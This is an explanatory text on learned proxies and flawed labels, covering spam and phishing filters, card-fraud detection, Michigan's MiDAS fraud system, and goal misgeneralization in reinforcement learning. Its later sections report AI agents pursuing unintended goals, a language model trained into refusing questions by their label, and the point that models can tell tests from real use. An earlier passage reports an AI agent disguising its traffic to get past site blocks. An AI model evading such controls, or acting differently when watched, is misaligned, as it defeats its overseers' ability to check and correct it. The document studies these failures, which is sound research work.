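Training the filter on data from 2021 instead of 2016 recovered 12 of the 29 percentage points of lost detection but did not reduce false positives. The age of the training data may not explain the whole loss, because the 2016 filter did worse on links from 2019 than on those from 2021, and the datasets came from several sources. Fernando and Komninos added a correction that compares each link with known phishing and legitimate links and changes its label if it is closer to the other class. With this correction, the 2016 filter caught 74.1% of the phishing links from 2024 and flagged 10.3% of the legitimate ones. Both results were better than those of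 the uncorrected 2021 filter.

Moving a filter to a new workplace can hurt its performance as much as the passing of years. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) applied a filter trained on Enron mail to synthetic emails from the staff of an operational facility. The filter transferred poorly, and moving its threshold was not enough to fix it, because no threshold can block a phishing email while letting through a genuine request that the filter scores as more suspicious. The filter had to learn from the new workplace's mail which requests were part of approved routines.

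### Reports from recipients

Recipients can supply such examples. A recipient knows whether she signed up for a newsletter or was expecting an invoice, which the text alone may not show. Their reports also cover mail that bait addresses could not collect, and they often arrive within hours, much sooner than labels for card fraud. Lowd and Meek could train on half a million messages only because Hotmail users had volunteered to label some of their mail as spam or legitimate.

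These labels were unreliable. Lowd and Meek set their filters to block 10% of the mail that users had called legitimate, which would be far too much for a real inbox. They explained that some of these apparent errors were errors in the labels, because users mislabel messages by accident or out of malice, or disagree about what spam is. They therefore considered the raw error rates meaningless and reported only comparisons. Each user had also labelled too few messages to train a personal filter, so Lowd and Meek had to train one for everybody, which would have combined Anna's and Ben's opinions of the newsletter.

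A report button also biases the labels, because annoyed people press it while most contented people do nothing. Suppose the garden centre's newsletter goes to 10,000 subscribers, of whom 200 report it and 50 mark it as "not spam". Then 80% of the labels are "spam", although 98% of the subscribers never complained. A provider that knows how many copies it delivered can partly correct for this, but it still can't tell whether the subscribers who did nothing liked the newsletter or never opened it.

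The filter's own decisions also affect which labels it receives. Few people look through their spam folder, so a legitimate message that lands there will probably never be corrected. If the provider counts uncorrected messages as confirmed spam, the filter learns from its own false positives and becomes more likely to repeat them. Spammers can also distort the labels by opening accounts and marking their own messages as legitimate. A provider could avoid much of this by asking trusted users to label a random sample of their mail, including some messages that the filter had blocked.

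Expert labels can be wrong too. The Nazario collection, a standard source of phishing emails for training and testing filters, includes one that Gemini kept classifying as valid once it was given the sender and links. Toth and colleagues looked into the email and found that a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had written it as a genuine inquiry. Any filter that correctly let it through would have been scored as making an error.

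## Fraud detection in card payments and unemployment benefits

When a bank declines an honest card payment, the payment never happens, so the bank can't find out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Banks therefore learn much more about the frauds they miss than about the honest customers they turn away. Michigan's system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits had a similar problem. Fraud was also harder to detect there, because a false statement to the agency was fraud only if the claimant had meant to deceive.

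### Scoring a payment

A thief who buys a television with a stolen card sends the bank much the same data as the card's owner would. The intended class is payments the owner did not authorize, but the data do not record whether she authorized them, so the bank's model has to rely on proxies such as the amount, the type of shop, the country and the time since the card's last payment. It uses these to compute a score, which we can treat as the probability p that the payment is fraudulent.

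Let L be what the bank loses by approving a fraudulent payment, and H what it loses by declining an honest one, in fees and goodwill. Declining is cheaper on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + L)

For a $200 payment and an H of $10, the bank should decline whenever p is above 10/210, or about 5%. About 95% of payments just above this threshold are honest, so even a bank with a good model and a sensible threshold will turn away many honest customers. It can reduce the harm by abstaining, for instance by texting the customer to ask whether she made the payment.

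### Labels that come late or never

A bank usually learns that it approved a fraudulent payment when the customer notices it. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long the bank took to block a card after the first fraud on it. The bank blocked 1% of the cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

Other estimates of the delay are much longer. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts it at 30 to 180 days, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment systems commonly use windows of 120 days or more to evaluate a fraud model. Most of the gap probably arises because blocking a card and settling a dispute are different events.

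Honest payments take longest to confirm, because hardly anyone contacts a bank to say that a payment was fine. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains that labels for fraud arrive quickly, while most labels for honest payments arrive only after a fixed period. If thieves first used 1,000 cards yesterday, the bank will have blocked about 300 of them by today. If it retrains its model today and counts every payment without a complaint as honest, the model will learn to approve payments like those on the other 700. Waiting ten days would correct most of these labels, but the training data would then miss any tricks thieves invented in the meantime.

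In their 2015 study of this problem, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that the bank would learn the labels of most payments several days later, once customers had had time to react. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes a method that trains on both the few alerts that investigators check promptly and the older payments whose labels have since arrived. The older labels are out of date, and some are wrong because customers rarely check their statements. The investigators' labels are recent, but they cover only payments that already looked suspicious, so a model trained on them alone would learn from hardly any ordinary payments.

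Parreira and Prati (2026) tested eleven datasets with seven lengths of label delay and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), which cites their result, distinguishes delay from the more serious problem of selection, which concerns which labels arrive at all. If both delay and selection are independent of the model's decision and of the label itself, an estimate of the model's performance is only out of date. In card payments neither is independent, because frauds get their labels sooner than honest payments do, and most declined payments get none.

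Suppose a bank declines 10,000 payments in a week, half of them honest, and approves 1,000 frauds. Within a few months, complaints will reveal most of those frauds but almost nothing about the 5,000 honest customers it declined. If the bank counts every declined payment as a fraud, it will conclude that it caught 10,000 frauds out of 11,000, or 91%, with no false positives. In fact it caught 5,000 out of 6,000, or 83%, and half of the payments it declined were honest.

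The bank could estimate the honest share of the payments it would otherwise decline by approving a random sample of them and waiting for complaints. A sample of 500 would give an estimate to within about 4 percentage points. About 250 would be frauds, which at $200 each would cost $50,000. That is a lot to pay for one estimate, but the bank would also get labelled examples of payments it normally declines, and it would not need to repeat the exercise every week. Texting customers is cheaper, although those who ignore the text may differ from those who reply.

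A bank can use other evidence while it waits for labels. More than 90% of the accounts in the 2022 study of blocking times had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud. A burst of odd purchases may expose the first fraud before the customer notices anything. Banks can also watch for changes in the overall mix of payments. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from American Express, adapts statistical process control for this, which factories use to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment.

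Without labels, however, a bank can detect only changes in the payments themselves. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 gift cards a day, and thieves go from buying 10 to buying 100 while honest sales fall by 90. If the thieves' purchases look like everyone else's, the bank sees no change, even though fraud has risen tenfold. Estimating a model's accuracy from its own confidence does not solve this. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that such estimates are typically too high when the pattern of fraud has changed.

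### Honest customers who send a bot

Automated behaviour used to be a good sign of fraud. In card testing, thieves use programs to try out stolen card numbers on small purchases, while most honest customers used to fill in the checkout page by hand. Now some customers have an AI agent shop for them. Payments Industry Intelligence's *AI agents expose a costly blind spot in fraud prevention* points out that these agents work fast, compare many offers and complete purchases with little visible human input, so they can resemble the bots that fraud systems were built to block. An agent's purchase is a novel instance of an honest payment, but it is automated, as card testing is.

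There seems to be no reliable public count of how often shops wrongly block purchases by AI agents. In April 2026, Chargebacks911 warned that merchants were losing revenue "at scale" because their systems mistook legitimate agents for fraudulent bots, according to Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns Merchants That AI Shopping Agents Are Triggering False Fraud Alerts* (2026). Chargebacks911 sells help with disputed payments, so it benefits if merchants worry about this. The problem is still plausible, because PayPal lists "indicators of non-human behavior" among its fraud signals on the same page that explains how it protects sellers when agents make purchases.

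PayPal may well be right to keep that signal. Signifyd, which also sells fraud protection, says that AI-driven card testing rose by 175% between the first four months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Honest and criminal automation can grow at the same time, and the balance between them is what matters to a shop.

Suppose a shop used to receive 200 automated orders a month, 190 from thieves and 10 from honest customers. Blocking all of them made sense when 95% were fraudulent. A year later, thieves' orders have risen by 175%, to about 520, and honest customers' agents place 1,000, so 34% of automated orders are fraudulent. That is probably still far above the rate for orders that people type in themselves, so automation still helps detect fraud when combined with other features. But a rule that blocks every automated order now rejects about two honest orders for each fraudulent one.

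The shop might not notice the change, because a blocked order leads to no dispute and the agent can buy from a competitor. Approving a random sample would help here too.

Another remedy is to have honest agents identify themselves. An agent could sign each request with a secret key, and the shop could check the signature against a register of known operators. E-Commerce Times reports that Human Security and Riskified, two fraud-protection companies, are offering merchants a framework for identifying shopping agents and deciding which to trust. The companies say it will reduce wrongful refusals, but that is a claim about their own product.

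A signature can show who operates an agent, but not that the person using it owns the card. A thief could give a stolen card to a well-known agent, so the bank would still have to score the payment. The scheme also covers only operators who take part. Kairal, a vendor's blog and not a strong source, says that most agent traffic carries no identification. It adds that Cloudflare, an internet company, documented the AI company Perplexity disguising its traffic as an ordinary Chrome browser when websites blocked its declared crawlers. If shops start to treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud, an honest agent from a small developer will come under suspicion for lacking one, like the Tornado with the dead transponder.

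Some shops do not want agents even when the customer is honest. According to Kairal, eBay has banned agents that buy on a user's behalf since February 2026, and Amazon is suing Perplexity over an agent that it says poses as a human. When eBay turns away an honest customer's agent, the refusal is a false positive if the goal is to detect fraud, but not if the goal is to detect buyers that eBay has banned. A shop that uses one filter for both will find it hard to measure how well it detects either.

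### How Michigan's computer found fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further than most banks and had a computer system decide who had committed fraud, largely without human review. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed "logic trees", sets of if-then rules that the agency had written.

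MiDAS first compared what a claimant had reported with what employers had reported. When it found a difference, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If she did not reply within 10 days, or 14 if she dealt with the agency on paper, MiDAS recorded that she had knowingly deceived the agency. It did the same if she chose certain answers, even if she also said she had not given false information on purpose. MiDAS then sent out notices of the finding. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the system demanded repayment, a penalty and interest, and could then intercept her tax refunds. After that, the agency could take money from her wages.

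Agency staff could carry out most of these steps by hand, but they used the same logic trees.

### Earnings spread over weeks without work

People claim unemployment benefits by the week, but the agency often had only a quarterly total from the employer, which MiDAS divided evenly among the weeks. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), MiDAS treated it as fraud if a claimant reported no income for any week of a quarter in which she had earned something. That appeal decision took the plaintiffs' allegations as true for the purpose of the ruling.

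A woman might earn $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lose her job. She would claim benefits for the other eight weeks and truthfully report no earnings for them. Her earnings for the quarter would total $6,500, an average of $500 a week.

| | Weeks 1–5 | Weeks 6–13 |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each week | $1,300 | $0 |
| What she reported | Nothing, as she was not claiming | $0 |
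| Weekly earnings after averaging | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent unreported earnings while on benefits | None | $500 a week |

If her benefit was $300 a week and the agency decided she should have received none of it, she would owe $2,400. The penalty for an overpayment of that size was four times the amount, so she would owe another $9,600.

Averaging does little harm when wages are steady. But people who claim unemployment benefits have usually just lost a job or are working irregularly, so the agency was using the method on the people for whom it works worst. The consulting firm CSG had recommended averaging only when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72% of the findings the agency reversed in that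 year's review had relied on averaging. By then the US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice.

Missing data may have caused further errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records obtained by the Detroit Free Press that point to a major fault in importing data. The system often accused people without having all the information it needed, a problem that better rules would not have fixed.

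### Silence as a proxy for intent

Even a perfect record of weekly wages would have shown only that the agency had overpaid a claimant. The claimant may have lied, but she may also have misread the form or confused her pay before and after tax. In its 2020 opinion, the court found that MiDAS was not programmed to determine whether a claimant had intentionally misled the agency.

Since there can be no fraud finding without an overpayment, the share of flagged people who committed fraud is

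P(fraud | flagged) = P(overpaid | flagged) × P(intent | overpaid and flagged)

If half of the flagged people had been overpaid, and a fifth of those had lied, then 10% of the flags would have correctly identified fraud. With perfect wage records, everyone flagged would have been overpaid, but still only 20% would have committed fraud.

The questionnaire could have helped identify fraud if honest people had usually answered it and dishonest people had not. But it went to online accounts that many people had stopped checking, and according to the plaintiffs MiDAS searched claims going back six years. The logic trees treated a failure to answer as conclusive evidence of fraud. Suppose, though, that 90% of the people who had lied failed to answer, along with 80% of those who had not lied. Not answering would then multiply the odds of fraud by 90/80, or 1.125, and raise the probability from 10%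 to about 11%.

Answering the questionnaire was also risky. As quoted in the appeal decision, it asked claimants why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The listed answers included needing the money, not understanding how to report earnings, and thinking the employer had reported them. The last two describe honest mistakes, and even someone who needed the money may have been telling the truth. The form did not explain why the agency suspected fraud, which made it hard for an honest person to clear up a misunderstanding.

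Some of these faults came from deliberate choices. CSG had advised the agency to offer fewer answers that led to a finding of no fraud, and to change a culture in which staff avoided fraud findings as too punitive. It had also advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the system recommended, and to make the form show claimants that they had to reply, but the agency did neither.

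Intent is hard to label even for a careful investigator. A cardholder can usually say whether a payment was hers, and most have no reason to lie. A benefit claimant knows whether she meant to deceive the agency, but if she did, she has a strong reason to deny it. Even an admission may not establish intent. One plaintiff told the court that she had reported a wrong amount by mistake, but in 2017, during her bankruptcy, she had signed a judgment admitting the fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70. The agency had earlier demanded $32,748, so she had a good reason to sign whether or not she had lied.

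An investigator can still find evidence of intent, for instance by checking whether the claimant reported the same job correctly in other weeks, or by phoning her. That takes staff time, which the agency was trying to save. The agency could have saved some of that time by letting MiDAS find discrepancies, correcting the payments after asking the employer for weekly wages, and leaving any accusation of fraud to a person.

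### What the 93% error rate measures

Michigan Public's *State review* (December 2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that the state had found the system wrong in 93% of those it checked. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact count as 20,965 of 22,427 cases, or 93.5%. The district court's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018) repeats the figure in setting out the plaintiffs' allegations, but attributes the review to the state's Auditor General, while the news reports attribute it to the agency.

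The 93% figure is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of claimants MiDAS accused, and it does not measure how many frauds the system missed. It also covers only cases that the computer decided by itself. The agency later reviewed about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part, and by May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%. This rate may be lower because staff prevented some errors, or because they handled cases that were stronger to begin with.

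The full review ended in August 2017. It covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people who had received a penalty and had not appealed, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). WKAR (2017) reports that the state reversed about 44,000 of the cases, or 70%, and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before. If the 62,784 cases include the 22,427 from the first review, as seems likely, the agency reversed about 57% of the rest. By 2019 it had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

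A reversal does not prove that the claimant was honest. In the 2017 review, the agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which the agency often had trouble getting. Some of these claimants may have hidden earnings, but reversing their cases was still right because the agency had no good evidence against them. If the agency followed the same rule in 2016, the 93% is better understood as the share of findings it could not support than as the share of accused people who were innocent.

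Appeals could have alerted the agency earlier. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), a state audit found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed. The review of automatic findings, which was not limited to people who had appealed, produced nearly the same rate, so the tendency of people with good cases to appeal is unlikely to be the main reason the figure was so low.

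Most of the accused never appealed, and many did not learn of the finding until the 30 days for appealing had passed. An agency that took their silence as agreement would have thought MiDAS very accurate, just as a bank would think its own system very accurate if it counted every declined payment as a fraud. A customer whose card is declined finds out immediately, but Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the federal case, said she discovered her debt only while preparing for bankruptcy. The agency sought $7,095 in repayment and a $28,380 penalty. The court noted that the agency had posted notices to her online account and that she admitted deleting some of its emails.

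The agency also had less reason than a bank to look for its false positives. A bank that wrongly declines a payment loses a fee and perhaps a customer. Michigan put the penalties and interest into a fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public. Wrongful findings added to that fund, and the people who paid could not switch to another agency. This does not show that anyone kept the system running for the money.

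Stephen Geskey, who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the district court's second opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021). The director switched off the automatic findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the Department of Labor told her that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone has committed fraud. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

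### The court cases

The lawsuits were mostly about whether people had received fair notice and a chance to respond, and less about whether the rules could identify fraud. In February 2017 the agency settled a first federal case, which sought changes to the system. According to Bridge Michigan, the settlement ended the averaging of earnings and required the state to give people notice and a chance to respond before it started collecting money.

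The second federal case, Cahoo's, sought damages from officials and contractors. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the claim about fair procedure go ahead. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that none of them had lost ongoing benefits. The Sixth Circuit held in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that the two remaining officials were immune, because no earlier case had clearly established that such forms and procedures were unlawful. It did not decide whether the forms had violated the plaintiffs' rights. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

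Claimants did better in the state courts. The agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 and took his tax refund, even though he had protested before the deadline. It later accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing, and it returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that people in his position could sue the state for damages under its constitution.

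The state agreed to a $20 million settlement three months later, and a judge gave it final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people shared the money (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), far fewer than the 40,000 or so whom the agency says it wrongly accused. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that the settlement covered only people who had been forced to pay, or had lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves.

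Michigan has also passed a law against fraud findings that rest solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The law puts a person back into the decision, but its effect depends heavily on what that person does. An examiner who followed the old logic trees by hand would still have treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent.

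## A game agent trained to reach a coin

The Michigan agency wrote down its rules, so a court could read them years later and see that they used silence as a proxy for intent. Nobody writes such a rule for a system that learns by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that depends on the result. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The designer conveys the intended class through the reward, but the agent may learn to rely on a proxy feature that the designer never thought of.

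In the best-known example, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a simple video game (*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it. A 2022 version of the paper, led by Langosco, called this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, a name Rohin Shah of DeepMind had suggested.

### The coin at the right-hand end

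*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to test whether agents can cope with levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, behind monsters and other obstacles that kill the agent on contact. Only the coin earns a reward. The level ends when the agent gets the coin, dies or has taken 1,000 steps.

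Koch and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still got past obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, picking the coin up only if it ran into it by chance.

The intended class is coins, wherever they lie, but the agent acted as if the class were the right-hand ends of levels. It made a false negative error whenever it ran past a coin and a false positive error whenever it ran to a right-hand end with no coin. The coins had changed only in position, which had been a perfect proxy feature in training.

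Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, reran the experiment, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%, so an agent can pick up most of the coins just by passing through the levels. The gap of 3.6 percentage points is too large to be chance in so many levels, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. When they watched it play, they saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their rates differ from those in the original paper, which used a different baseline.

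Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test, and even 2% made a large difference. By Armstrong's count, an agent that only ran right would still get 59% of the moved coins. With the coin moved in 2% of the levels, it would miss 41% of the reward on those levels, or about 0.8% of the total. It seems that a small difference in reward can be enough to teach the right goal.

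### Keys and chests

In another of the games, the agent walks through a maze that contains keys and chests. It needs a key to open a chest, each key works once, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had the reverse. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

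In CoinRun, the right and wrong goals earned exactly the same reward in training, but here they earned only nearly the same, because picking up a key gives no reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which proposes a training method to reduce the problem, compares two kinds of level. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the agent needs every key, so an agent that pursues keys for their own sake only collects some of them slightly too early. With 10 keys and 3 chests, 7 keys are useless, and fetching them delays opening the chests.

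Even that delay matters little. Koch and colleagues discounted rewards by 0.1% for each step of delay, so a detour of 50 steps would reduce the value of a chest by only about 5%.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found something similar in a game where apples earn a reward and shields protect the agent from monsters. They trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were very useful. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though shields had never earned it a reward. The training contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, but an agent with the wrong goal did well enough in short games. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained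 on the full 200.

### Why more of the same levels would not help

In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earn the same reward on every training level. Someone watching the training could not use it to work out which of the two the designer wants. Each level is equally likely under either goal, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and the observer's odds stay the same however many levels of this kind she watches.

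What the agent learns then depends on its own tendencies, which researchers call inductive biases. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to run right because doing so is simple. They also expect agents to learn proxies that can be achieved more often than the true goal, which would help explain the result with the keys.

The researchers tested a case in which neither option was simpler in this way. They trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted gems or yellow things. If she had never thought about it, the case resembles Hart's toy car, and there is no right answer until she decides.

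Reinforcement learning can also magnify a small initial preference. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealized learner that has several fixed policies, or ways of behaving, and adjusts how often it uses each. They proved that policies with less than the highest reward die out. Among policies tied for the highest reward, those used more often at the start increase their lead over the others.

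Suppose an untrained agent runs for the right-hand end in 30% of games, heads for the coin in 10%, and reaches neither in the other 60%. The first two policies always earn the full reward and the third earns nothing. In the idealized model, by the time failures have fallen to 1% of games, the agent runs for the end 24 times as often as it heads for the coin, up from three times as often. The ratio grows, even though both policies earn the same reward, because the agent runs for the end more often and so that policy is reinforced more while there are still failures to replace. A real network does not choose from a fixed set of policies, so the figure of 24 is only an illustration.

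### A formal statement of the ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the argument in general terms. Let S be the set of conditions under which training takes place, U the reward used in training, and V some other reward. The training is ambiguous between U and V if

for every condition s in S, the policies that are best for U are exactly the policies that are best for V.

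V diverges substantially from U if, under some condition, every policy best for V does very badly on U. In CoinRun, S contains the levels with the coin at the right-hand end, U rewards getting the coin, and V rewards reaching the end. The two rewards diverge on levels where the coin lies off the path to the end.

Friedl and colleagues then prove that if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, and the training method may produce any agent that does optimally in S, the method may produce an agent that pursues V outside S. The proof takes one step, since an agent that pursues V does optimally in training and so the method may produce it.

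The result is less alarming than the word "impossibility" suggests, because it shows only what may happen. Real learners favour some optimal agents over others, and a lucky or well-informed designer might have a learner that favours coins. The definition also doesn't specify how badly an agent has to do to meet it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly criticizes the 2022 definition by Langosco and colleagues for formalizing what it means to be goal-directed but not what counts as low reward. An agent that gets 59% of the coins, for example, is doing badly only compared with what it could have got.

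Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in systems that answer questions people cannot check. Suppose developers train a system to say whether computer code is correct, using labels from an engineer. Even if she labels every training example correctly, her labels fit both "code that is correct" and "code that the engineer would call correct". The two classes differ on code whose flaws are too subtle for her to see. A game designer can very easily move the coin in 2% of levels, but the engineer cannot supply the equivalent here, which would be correct labels for code she misjudges.

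### Predicting what an agent will go for

If the learner's tendencies determine how its goal generalises, it would help to know them in advance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then a second. Brown and Young then tested each agent in 276 unfamiliar environments, each with a different pair of objects, running 100 games in each to see which object the agent reached first. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had met in training.

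The agents could have behaved erratically, since nothing in their training prepared them to choose between two objects. In fact their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties.

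Shape usually mattered more than colour, but it depended on the shape. An agent trained to find red crosses mostly went for crosses of any colour, while one trained to find red diamonds mostly went for red things. Of all the features, agents preferred crosses most and black least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The earlier experiment with the yellow star had suggested that colour matters more than shape. The two studies used different networks and pictures, so neither result is a safe guide to what another system will learn.

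Agents trained on two goals in succession also still valued features of the first goal after learning the second. If both goals were red, for example, the agents came to value red even more and learned much less about the second goal's shape. A designer who looked only at the last stage of training would miss these effects.

Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's scores from its training history alone. It simulates each stage of training by raising the score of the current goal to a fixed level, which also raises or lowers the scores of other objects, depending on how similarly the network seems to treat them. With their fitted values, the predicted scores for an agent trained only on red crosses are 1.43 for a red cross, 0.57 for a blue cross and −1.34 for a red ring, where reaching nothing counts as 0. The model therefore predicts that when a game contains a blue cross and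 a red ring, this agent will reach the cross first in about 58% of games, the ring first in 9%, and neither in the rest.

Across 298 agents, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, versions of the model did as follows.

| What the model knows about the training | How often it picks the preferred object |
|---|---|
| All goals, in order | 87.7% |
| All goals, but not their order | 87.1% |
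| Only the last goal | 77.3% |

Knowing about earlier goals clearly helps, but their order adds little on average. These figures come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, though its prediction error was only about 1% higher on agents left out of the fitting. The 87.7% also includes some credit for predicting when an agent would reach neither object, and it falls to 79% without those games.

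This is good evidence that one can predict a learned goal from the training, at least in a simple world. All the agents had the same kind of network and learned by the same algorithm, and Brown and Young trained each only once. Brown and Young also knew every feature that could matter because they had drawn the objects themselves, whereas nobody knows every relevant feature of spam or unused files.

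### A language model that answers only some questions

Barzdukas and colleagues tested their idea about competing policies on language models. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The model then responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding each correct answer. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were identical apart from the label.

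The model had not lost any knowledge. Alice's policy earned more reward on A, so it took over, along with its habit of refusing B. A policy of answering every question would have earned just as much as Alice's, but the first stage of training had left no such policy to reinforce. When the researchers trained on B instead, Bob's policy took over and accuracy on A fell to zero. They saw the same pattern in several other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

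In another version, the labels were years, and the model had learned three policies. Each answered questions up to a different year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025, and then on those labelled 2026, fixed the model's performance on each of those years, but its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. Spam filters benefit from regular retraining on new examples, but this model would have needed retraining every year.

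The researchers trained these policies into the model on purpose, and they call the setup deliberately simple. The experiment shows that training can improve a language model on one part of a class while making it useless on the rest. It does not measure how often this happens when nobody arranges it. The labels are less artificial than they look, because a model could base its behaviour on whether it is being tested, just as this one did on a letter. Barzdukas and colleagues point to extensive evidence that leading models can tell a test from real use.

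### Whether the agent had a goal or a habit

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent had no goal, and so couldn't have had the wrong one, but only a habit of running right that happened to lead to the coin in training.

A test in the 2022 version of the paper partly supports the sceptic. The agent's network has two outputs, an "actor" that picks the next action and a "critic" that estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Koch and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back, but all 114 times this one ran through it and kept going.

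| Level | If it wants the coin | If it wants to reach the end wall | If it just moves right | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Ran to the end |
| Coin behind it | Turns back | Stays at the wall | Pushes against the wall | Jumped against the wall |
| End wall it can pass through | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Runs on | Ran on |

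"Moves right" is a better description than "wants to reach the end" because it fits all three rows. The movement is not a blind habit, however, since the agent also has to time its jumps and avoid monsters. One could test whether the agent has a goal or a habit by blocking its usual route and seeing whether it reaches the same place another way. In CoinRun, the test could be a level where the agent has to go left first to reach the right-hand end. An agent with only a habit of moving right would get stuck there, instead of turning round as an agent with the goal would.

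One of the maze experiments comes close to testing whether an agent has a goal or only a habit of moving in certain directions. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. Every maze needs different turns, and some routes must lead left or down for a while, so an agent that only had a habit of moving up and right would often reach a dead end. It therefore makes more sense to describe this agent as having a goal.

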